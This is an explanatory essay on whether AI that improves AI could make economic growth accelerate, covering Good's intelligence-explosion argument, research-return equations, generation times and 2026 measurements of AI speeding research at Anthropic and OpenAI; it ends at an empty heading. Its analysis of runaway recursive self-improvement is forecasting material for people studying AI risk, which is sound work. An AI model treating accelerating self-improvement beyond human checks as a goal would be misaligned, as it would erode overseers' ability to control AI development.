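# Could AI that improves AI make economic growth accelerate, and how much more is each generation worth?

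## The claim that AI could make economic growth speed up

Economic growth is the yearly increase in an economy's output. Output, or gross domestic product (GDP), is the market value of everything the economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. In rich countries, it has long grown by about 2 percent a year. Some economists and AI researchers think that artificial intelligence could raise that rate a great deal, and some think it could make growth keep accelerating.

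The argument has three steps. First, AI systems help with AI research, so better AI arrives sooner. Second, more capable AI does more valuable work. Third, that work raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips, data and research, which lead to better AI again. Each step needs its own evidence, because any of them could be true while the others are false.

### Good's argument

The best-known early statement comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines". Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion"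 that left human intelligence far behind. He added that people would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

This is a claim about machines improving machines. The passage contains nothing about production, wages or growth. Three years earlier Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had come a little closer to economics. He expected medicine to make giant strides every month, and he expected unemployment, because the main machines would design efficient low-grade robots. He also predicted an "explosive development in science", and explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than anything before in any science. That is still a prediction about discovery, with no estimate of what it would do to output. (His guess for the date was 1978.)

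Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general economic speedup. He adds that economists had already modelled speedups that involved no machines smarter than humans.

Even as a claim about machines, Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement could be smaller than the last. Suppose the first is worth 10 points, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine is better than the one that designed it, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Good needed a further premise about the size of the improvements. Yudkowsky quotes one version, the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.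 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection in economic terms, arguing that the explosion may not follow if new ideas get harder to find or if research runs short of something that AI cannot supply.

### How better AI would reach the wider economy

Cunningham and colleagues fill in what Good left out by describing the whole process with three production functions, which are rules for how much output a given set of inputs yields.

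Human and AI researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. Between 2019 and 2026, such improvements cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700. Algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used for training together produce AI capability, which contributes to economic output.

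This system has two feedback loops. In the short one, better AI does better research inside the AI laboratory, which produces better AI. The long one passes through the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues illustrate it in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* with an AI that can do 20 percent of the tasks workers used to do in every sector, including research. Adding more of these AI workers raises output directly, because they produce goods and services, and indirectly, because they help invent better methods. Some of the extra output can then go toward more computing power, which is used to run more AI workers and train better ones.

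The long loop also works within a single company, which sells AI services and buys chips with the revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening. The world's AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to Davidson and colleagues. But that pace is weaker evidence for the loop than it looks, because outside investors have so far paid for most of what the laboratories spend, in expectation of future output.

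The long loop can run without the short one. Even if AI were useless for AI research, better AI could still raise output, and the extra output could be spent on more training computation, which makes better AI. The short loop could also run fast inside the laboratories while output hardly rose.

### Growth rates, doubling times and singularities

A growth rate is easiest to picture as a doubling time. At 2 percent a year, output doubles in 35 years, so a person sees perhaps two doublings in a lifetime. At 10 percent it doubles in a little over 7 years, at 15 percent in 5 years, at 30 percent in about 2 years and 8 months, and at 100 percent every year. After ten years of growth at 2 percent, an economy is 22 percent larger. At 10 percent it is 2.6 times as large, at 30 percent almost 14 times, and at 100 percent more than a thousand times.

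Those are all cases of exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate stays the same. In superexponential growth the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the doubling times shrink fast enough, infinitely many of them fit into a finite period, and the formula gives infinity at a particular date, called a finite-time singularity. The table compares three imaginary economies whose first doubling takes 20 years.

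| Kind of growth | Percentage growth rate | Successive doubling times, in years | Time to reach about 1,000 times the starting output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 200 years |
| Superexponential, no singularity | Rises | 20, 10, 6.7, 5 | About 59 years |
| Superexponential, with a finite-time singularity | Rises faster | 20, 10, 5, 2.5 | Just under 40 years, with infinity at year 40 |

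A short equation covers the top and bottom rows. Let Y be output, and let its increase per year be a × Y^c, where a and c are fixed numbers. If c is 1, growth is exponential. If c is above 1, however slightly, output reaches infinity at a definite date, called a singularity. That date depends heavily on how far c is above 1. An economy that starts at 2 percent growth a year reaches its singularity after 50 years if c is 2. If c is 1.1, it takes 500 years, and the acceleration would be barely noticeable for most of that time.

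Nothing physical becomes infinite. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that frictions in finite systems usually slow growth long before the singularity, producing an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows where those frictions would set in for AI research. A singularity in a model is therefore best read as meaning that growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

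Writers on this subject also use the word "explosive", in more than one sense. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines it as growth of more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the rate typical of today's leading economies. Specifically, world output in some year must exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 60 and it rose to 90 the next year, it would have grown by 50 percent but would still be below its earlier peak.

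This threshold measures how fast an economy grows, not whether its growth is accelerating. An economy growing at a steady 35 percent a year meets it every year. Growth that rises from 2 percent to 3 and then to 5 is accelerating but is still too slow to qualify. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, call an economy explosive when its feedback loops give increasing returns, which in their model eventually produces a singularity. Erdil and Besiroglu's usage is more convenient because anyone can check it against published statistics, and "superexponential" already covers the other meaning.

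### Elasticity and diminishing returns

Whether the loops speed up or fade depends on how strongly the quantities in them respond to one another. Economists express this as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another, with everything else held fixed. If a bakery hires 10 percent more bakers, buys no new ovens, and ends up with 6 percent more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.6.

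Diminishing returns means that each additional unit of effort achieves less than the last. Someone who proofreads a long document might catch forty misprints on the first reading, ten on the second and two on the third, because the easy ones are gone, even though they read just as carefully each time. Returns also diminish in the bakery, where each extra baker adds less because all the bakers are waiting for the same ovens. AI research could face both problems, as the easy improvements run out and more AI researchers wait for computing power to run their experiments.

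Elasticities multiply along a chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent more AI capability raises the amount of useful work AI does by 5 percent, and that 10 percent more of this work raises output by 2 percent. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.1, so 10 percent more capability raises output by 1 percent. One small elasticity anywhere in the chain makes the whole effect small. Capability has no natural unit, so what counts as 10 percent more depends on the scale one picks. Elasticities can also change as the economy changes, so a loop that is strong today may weaken later.

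### Four different outcomes

People who say that AI will "transform the economy" could have any of four quite different futures in mind.

AI might raise output once without permanently changing the growth rate, which economists call a level effect. Suppose AI doubles what the economy can produce over twenty years. Growth would run at about 5.6 percent a year instead of 2 during that time, then return to 2. If the same doubling took only two years, growth would be 44 percent in each of them, so a one-time rise can count as explosive while it lasts. Erdil and Besiroglu take this possibility seriously. In one of their examples, AI does 90 percent of all tasks at almost no cost, and output rises a hundredfold. Spread over 17 years or less, that averages more than 30 percent growth a year. They consider this a weaker argument for explosive growth than their others, partly because the rise could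 take much longer.

Growth might instead settle at a permanently higher rate. After a century, an economy growing 4 percent a year is about 50 times its original size, compared with about 7 times at 2 percent. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson added machines that can take over human jobs to a standard growth model. Erdil and Besiroglu report that growth in the model rose from 4.3 percent a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, about 40 percent. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson also divides the past into eras with fixed doubling times, each growing 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before. This pattern rests on very few cases. One of his five eras concerns the growth of the universe and another the growth of brains, which leaves only two switches from one kind of economy to another.

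According to the full three-step argument, the growth rate itself would keep rising. This requires the loops to keep strengthening growth after AI has spread through the economy, so that each increase in output leads to a larger percentage increase later. A single wave of automation or a faster but steady rate of invention would not be enough.

Finally, AI could advance very fast without raising economic output much. Cunningham and colleagues split AI capability into a narrow kind, which helps to improve algorithms, and a broad kind, which helps to produce everything else. Only the narrow kind feeds back into AI research. It could accelerate while the broad kind lagged, for instance because computers can quickly check whether a program runs faster but can't quickly check most practical work, or because the data needed to learn that work are scarce. They acknowledge that the split is less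 clean in reality. They expect a narrow acceleration to include much of mathematics and programming and to have some effect on the economy, and it might later spill over into other work. Genewein and colleagues list examples of what AI systems have already done, including building a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and moving a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Moving the program saves money, but the proof adds almost nothing to this year's GDP.

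### What evidence bears on each step

The most useful comparison for judging whether AI speeds up AI research is between the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the growth of the effort put into it: researchers, experiments, and the computing power that runs AI assistants. If efficiency doubles only when effort doubles several times over, returns are diminishing fast. Cunningham and colleagues would also like randomised trials of how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model. Much of the evidence so far is researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues found no usable public figures for the share of research budgets spent on running AI.

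Test scores are poor evidence that a more capable AI does more valuable work, because a test score has no price. Better evidence would be how much customers pay for a new model compared with the old one, or how much it would cost to hire people for the same work. Revenue probably understates AI's value. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments that asked people how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots, and the estimated benefit to users was well above the companies' revenues. GDP counts market prices and leaves out this extra benefit, so AI can be worth a great deal to its users and still add little to measured output.

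Direct evidence is scarcest on AI's effect on output. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. That counts against a large effect so far, but it is much weaker evidence about later models or about firms that have had time to reorganise their work around AI. Cunningham and colleagues think data linking the use of AI on particular tasks to the output of firms or industries would help most.

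Even clear evidence of faster growth would not settle whether growth was accelerating. Ten years of 5 percent growth could reflect a one-time rise in output that was still under way, a permanently higher growth rate, or the start of an acceleration. Economists could distinguish the three only if the growth rate kept rising after most firms had adopted the technology.

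## When AI that improves AI research keeps accelerating

Better AI adds to AI research effort, which should speed up progress. But every improvement uses up an idea, and the ideas that remain tend to be harder to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. Economists model this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Others have since applied it to computer chips, crops, medicine and software.

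### The research equation

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and E for research effort. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the research equation is:

improvement in A per year = E^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work on a problem at once. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort yields only 1.41 times as much, because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, which they call "fishing out". Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

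growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

Each time A doubles, its growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β unless effort rises. If β is 0.5 and a research team of fixed size takes 6 months to double efficiency the first time, the next three doublings take about 8.5, 12 and 17 months.

A growing team can offset this. For growth to stay steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so efficiency doubles λ/β times each time effort doubles. This ratio is the return to research, r. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2.

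We can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that when efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5.

### Letting AI supply the effort

If AI systems do all of the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to A.

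In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, the two researchers need 3 months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress is slowing down. If each doubling instead takes only 50 percent more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers, so progress accelerates if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

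The research equation gives the same result. If A replaces E, the growth rate becomes A^λ ÷ A^β, or A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β) and the doubling time by 2^(β−λ). Since λ = r × β, the doubling time's factor equals 2^(β × (1−r)). So each doubling is shorter than the last if r is above 1, which makes the exponent negative, and longer if r is below 1.

The table works this out for a β of 0.5 and a first doubling of six months.

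| Return to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Doublings after 18 months | Doublings after 5 years | Date of singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.11 times | 6, 6.7, 7.4, 8.2 | 2.7 | 7.1 | None |
| 1 | The same | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 1.2 | 0.93 times | 6, 5.6, 5.2, 4.9 | 3.2 | 16 | About 7.5 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 6.1 | Past the singularity | About 1.7 years |

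After 18 months, efficiency has doubled 2.7 times with a return of 0.7 and 3.2 times with a return of 1.2, a difference that would be hard to see in noisy data. After five years, it has risen about 140-fold with the lower return and about 65,000-fold with the higher one.

Only r determines whether the doublings shorten, but β also affects how quickly they shorten. When r is 2 and β is 0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the singularity arrives after 3.9 years, compared with 1.7 years when β is 0.5.

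Progress that fizzles out can still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. They set λ to 1, which implies a larger β than in the table. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about 30-fold in under a year.

In this simple version, the AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that the equation describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, which would add to the effect. But the equation assumes that extra copies can do every part of the research, including whatever now requires people or more chips.

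### What past research has returned

The equation treats human and AI effort alike, so records of human research can give an estimate of r before AI takes over. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) collected such records for several industries and for the whole US economy. It defines research productivity as the growth rate that research achieves divided by the number of researchers. Research productivity for the whole economy has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, because research effort rose 23-fold while the economy's productivity growth slowed somewhat. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

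Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. To measure research effort, they added up research spending at 41 chip firms and equipment makers and divided it by the wages of college graduates. Transistor density kept growing at about 35 percent a year between 1971 and 2014, but that growth took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

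These figures don't rule out an intelligence explosion, because research productivity can fall sharply even when the return to research is high. Chip firms expanded their research very fast, and chips improved faster still. If λ is 1, the β that Bloom and colleagues calculate for chips is only 0.2, which makes r about 5. For the whole economy they find a β of 3.4, so r is about 0.3, and for corn r is lower still. If AI research had a return like the whole economy's, it would fizzle out quickly.

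Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised the funder Open Philanthropy, used the chip figures to argue for an intelligence explosion in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said computing per dollar rose a million-fold over the period, while labour rose 18-fold. A million is about 19.9 doublings and 18 is about 4.2, so computing per dollar doubled about 4.8 times for each doubling of labour. The industry therefore needed only about 16 percent more labour to keep up the pace after each doubling of computing. If AI systems had been doing the work, each doubling would have supplied 100 percent more labour, and most of the extra could have gone into making the next doubling faster.

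The exact ratio depends on which firms are included. By the narrowest industry-wide measure that Bloom and colleagues tried, effort rose only 8-fold, which puts r at about 7. Effort at Intel and AMD alone rose 352-fold, which puts r at about 2.5. All of these estimates are well above 1.

There are better reasons to doubt that the chip figures carry over to AI. The research spending paid for laboratory equipment as well as people, and AI researchers would replace only the people. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) assumes that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the input, and so lowers r for chips from about 5 to about 3. Shulman himself told Patel that any input AI can't supply would eventually become a bottleneck. He also thought software mattered more for an intelligence explosion, because better software can run immediately on every chip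 already in use, while a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards.

For software the estimates are lower and much less certain. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on work by the research group Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues developed ways to fit the research equation to data by adding random variation and looking for the exponents that best match the record. With the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for effort, the central estimate of r for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. In other areas, the central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for how much data game-playing AI needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

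Eth and Davidson then adjust these numbers by judgement. They first raise them to a range of about 1 to 4, because efficiency figures leave out new abilities and the improvements developers make after the main training run. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments each year, while AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would not. Forethought's note on automated AI research gives a later estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that software progress alone would accelerate at about 50 percent.

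A range of 0.5 to 2 leaves the outcome almost entirely uncertain, because in the table above it covers everything from steadily slowing progress to a singularity in under two years.

More data of the same kind may not narrow the range much. Erdil and colleagues explain that researchers often don't know what to count as effort. For computer chess, it could be the few people who work on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the smaller group usually grows much faster. Efficiency is also hard to measure, because a new algorithm may save far more computation on large problems than on small ones. Erdil and colleagues also found that in many cases no measure of effort predicts progress noticeably better than an equation in which effort makes no difference.

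Leaving out computing power biases estimates of r upwards. Suppose efficiency and the computing power available for experiments both doubled every year, while the number of researchers doubled every two years. Counting only researchers as effort gives an r of 2, but if computing power made up half of the effort, r was about 1.3. Cunningham and colleagues count both inputs and estimate that efficiency and effort each roughly tripled every year, which puts r at about 1. However, the efficiency figure dates from 2024, and they have no data on how laboratories divide their research budgets.

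### The condition for a longer loop

The analysis so far assumes that doubling efficiency doubles research effort. In a real laboratory, the effect is less direct because efficiency makes the models more capable, and the models help with only some of the research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for continued acceleration that accounts for this.

They call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate of A rises as A rises, even with human labour and computing power fixed. The growth rate is the yearly improvement in A divided by A, so it rises only if a 1 percent increase in A raises the yearly improvement by more than 1 percent.

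An increase in A affects the yearly improvement along two paths. One is direct, through the A^(1−β) in the research equation, and has an elasticity of 1−β. The other runs around the loop. Let k be the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, and m the elasticity of research effort with respect to capability. The elasticity of improvement with respect to effort is λ. Elasticities multiply along a path and add up across paths, so the condition is:

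(1−β) + λ × m × k > 1

Subtracting 1−β from both sides and dividing by β, which has to be positive, gives:

(λ/β) × m × k > 1

For progress to keep accelerating, the product of three factors must exceed 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to efficiency. In the simpler case where AI researchers run on a fixed stock of chips, the product of the last two factors, m × k, is 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1.

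A return above 1 is therefore not always enough to keep progress accelerating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 1.5, that 10 percent more efficiency raises capability by 20 percent, and that this raises research effort by 6 percent. Then k is 2, m is 0.3, the product of r, k and m is 0.9, and progress fizzles out. Capability has no natural unit, but the choice of scale doesn't affect the product, because a different scale would raise k and lower m by the same factor, or the reverse.

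They roughly calculate that the product is currently below 1 but rising. It could rise above 1 and then fall again. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of training that relies on two processes, only one of which AI can speed up. If each process uses half of the computing, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. The loop might look very strong for a time and then stall until AI could also improve the other process, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

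Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold using an idea from epidemics. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Similarly, an improvement in AI research ability sets off a growing chain of improvements if it raises later research productivity by more than the increasing difficulty of research lowers it. In his basic model, extra chips and researchers speed up progress without moving the system across the threshold, so fast progress alone is not evidence that the loop sustains itself.

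Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can cross the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose each unit of improvement at one of two laboratories leads to another 0.7 units there and 0.4 at its rival, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Improvement would die out at either laboratory in isolation, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.1. Someone measuring only one company could therefore miss an acceleration of the whole field.

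### Why the time per generation matters

These conditions leave out the time each round of improvement takes. The research equation assumes that an improvement adds to research effort immediately. In practice, laboratories have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Forethought argues that this delay makes a singularity much harder to reach than the equation implies.

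The generation time is the time it takes to go once around the loop. Suppose no generation can take less than a week. Then only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date however large the improvements are. A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite period, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero.

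The time each generation takes also has to shrink fast enough for the total to stay finite. Forethought takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers keeping Moore's Law going. Each doubling of chip speed makes the researchers think twice as fast, so if one doubling takes 2 years, the next takes 1 year, then half a year, and all of them are over within 4 years. If the generations instead took 1 year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, they would also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. The first 100 would take about 5.2 years and the first 1,000 about 7.5, and the total would keep growing without limit, so there would be no date for a singularity.

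A singularity requires infinitely many generations to fit into a year, however much each one improves A. If they do fit, the improvements can be small as long as their total grows without limit, so adding the same small amount to A each time is enough.

This is why shrinking doubling times can mislead. Suppose every generation takes a year and A goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The average doubling time is 12 months in the first year, then 6, 3 and 1.5 months in the next three. In the continuous equation, successive doublings that take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on lead to a singularity after 24 months. In this example there is no singularity, because ten years contain only ten generations.

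Growth like this is superexponential but has no singularity. The research equation can't produce it, because any faster-than-exponential growth in that equation ends in a singularity. Other continuous equations can produce it. For example, if A increases by A × log A per year, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Forethought suggests this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the total grew, because they could use one another's results. But even a little stepping on toes or fishing out would prevent it. When generations take a minimum time, however, increasing returns normally produce superexponential growth without a singularity.

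Eth and Davidson had already argued that training time would more likely delay an explosion than block it. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, for example, developers could use a factor of 3 to shorten training and the remaining factor of 10 to train a larger model. Repeating this would make each generation shorter than the last. Developers could also improve the software around a model without retraining it. Forethought replies that these quick improvements affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research and would soon run out. It adds that improving pretraining, the long first phase of training, takes months, and that a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. There is very likely a limit to how short a generation can get, but nobody knows whether it is closer to a month or an hour.

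The limit would matter well before a singularity. In Burtsev's model, an extra gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however many chips and researchers a laboratory adds. With a three-month cycle, it could grow at most about 5-fold a year.

If each generation also multiplies A by a fixed factor, Forethought expects the acceleration to be temporary. Growth would begin at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened the generations, settle into a much faster exponential once the generations could get no shorter, and finally level off. The change could still be drastic. If AI research ran ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

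It would be hard to tell during the acceleration whether it was heading for a singularity. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent might look like the approach to one, but if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, there would be no singularity. A loop measurement above 1 is also only limited evidence, because it covers the present range of A and a singularity depends on what happens far beyond it. Forethought suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

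Much also depends on what A measures. If A is the average time an AI system works before making a mistake, it becomes infinite once the system stops making mistakes on the tasks in the test. That would be useful but unremarkable, and the system might still be unable to learn a new job.

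## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Cunningham and colleagues used public figures to estimate the product that must exceed 1 for AI progress to keep accelerating without extra people or chips. Their calculation is short enough to redo with different assumptions, and some plausible assumptions move the result from below 1 to above 1.

### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many tests. A single test is of little use for comparing models released years apart, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability by finding the values that best fit all the scores. This can put two models on the same scale even if nobody ran them on the same tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than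 Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

Across past models, the index rises by about 4.5 points each time training computation doubles. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the index, which makes its elasticity 6.5. They also assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does as much as doubling computation. One index point is then worth 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, more efficiency. (These percentages are logarithmic, so they are slightly smaller than ordinary ones.)

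If the return to research is 1 (efficiency and effort both triple each year), a 15 percent gain in efficiency makes further improvements harder to find, and research effort must rise 15 percent to keep progress at the same pace. So if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by less than 15 percent, progress slows unless the laboratory adds people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues take the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. In February 2025 there had been no clear gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9 percent per point, and the product of the three factors is 0.56. For the product to reach 1, researchers would have had to become almost 12 times as productive over the same 16 points.

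The table shows how the answer moves when one or two inputs change.

| Assumptions | Effort gained per index point | Gain needed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| Researchers became twice as productive, not four times | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold gain, but people supply only half of research effort | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
| Return to research of 1.2 | 9% | 13% | 0.68 |
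| Return to research of 2.1 | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |
| Return of 2.1 and a twofold gain | 4% | 7% | 0.59 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 17% | 15% | 1.13 |

Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If effort still only triples, that implies a return of 2.1. But effort may have grown faster too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding assistants had risen 100-fold in six months. If such assistants made up just 5 percent of research effort on average, a 100-fold rise would lower the return to about 0.7, with efficiency still tripling each year.

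The last row matters most for the near future. Its product could be too low, because an average over 16 points hides any recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point now adds more to research than it used to. It could also be too high, because they think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and because people are only one of the inputs to research. The survey also asked about Claude Mythos Preview, which is not the model used elsewhere in the calculation. The best guess from these figures is still a product below 1, but it is uncertain.

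### Faster tasks, more code and better research

Most measurements of how much AI helps researchers are of time saved or code written. Both can increase without faster progress in algorithms, because AI can help researchers finish unnecessary tasks faster.

The best-designed study, though also the most out of date, is a trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran between February and June 2025. METR randomly chose which tasks 16 experienced open-source programmers could use AI tools on. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a 20 percent slowdown when AI was allowed. The programmers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

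METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but a growing number of developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial therefore probably lost many of the people who gain most, which biases the estimate downwards. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not time tasks reliably when developers ran several AI agents at once. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by writing and running code.)

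Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's own judgement. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers early in the year how much AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer without it, even though the project hardly needs one.

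Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

Anthropic's fourfold figure came from a poll of 130 people on the workplace chat program Slack. Cunningham and colleagues also cite two measurements from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By one, engineers there added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor guide to research, because AI can write long code as easily as short code and somebody has to check it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied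 718 firms and found that code review had become a bottleneck for this reason.

The other measurement is closer to research itself, comparing the decisions that Claude and human researchers make during AI research. Models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. These percentages don't measure how much better the winning decisions were.

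By August 2026, Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. Anthropic weights the tasks by how long they would take people, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. If that 26 percent took no human time and the rest took as long as before, each researcher would get about 35 percent more done, which is well short of double. The true figure could be higher because Claude also helps with the rest.

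### What OpenAI's agents can and cannot finish

The most detailed figures on separate tasks come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November. OpenAI took tasks that its researchers had handed to agents, estimated how long each would have taken a person, and used AI to help judge whether the agents had succeeded. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without human help rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

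Success rates differ greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Better models may explain only part of the rise, because researchers may also have learned to stop giving agents hopeless tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same.

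How much the agents run is much easier to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. By October the figure was 5.7 days per researcher, according to The Rundown AI. OpenAI's research productivity has not risen by the same factor, because some agents fail and some repeat one another's work. Researchers also complained of "AI slop", and in the first half of the year, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

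People still mostly set the direction of research. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote between January and August. Interviewees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an assessment from August 2026, found that leading agents still struggled when a research problem had no fixed goal. The researchers call this finding tentative, want a larger sample, and acknowledge that they were already known for a position in the debate.

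### Whether the models themselves are improving faster

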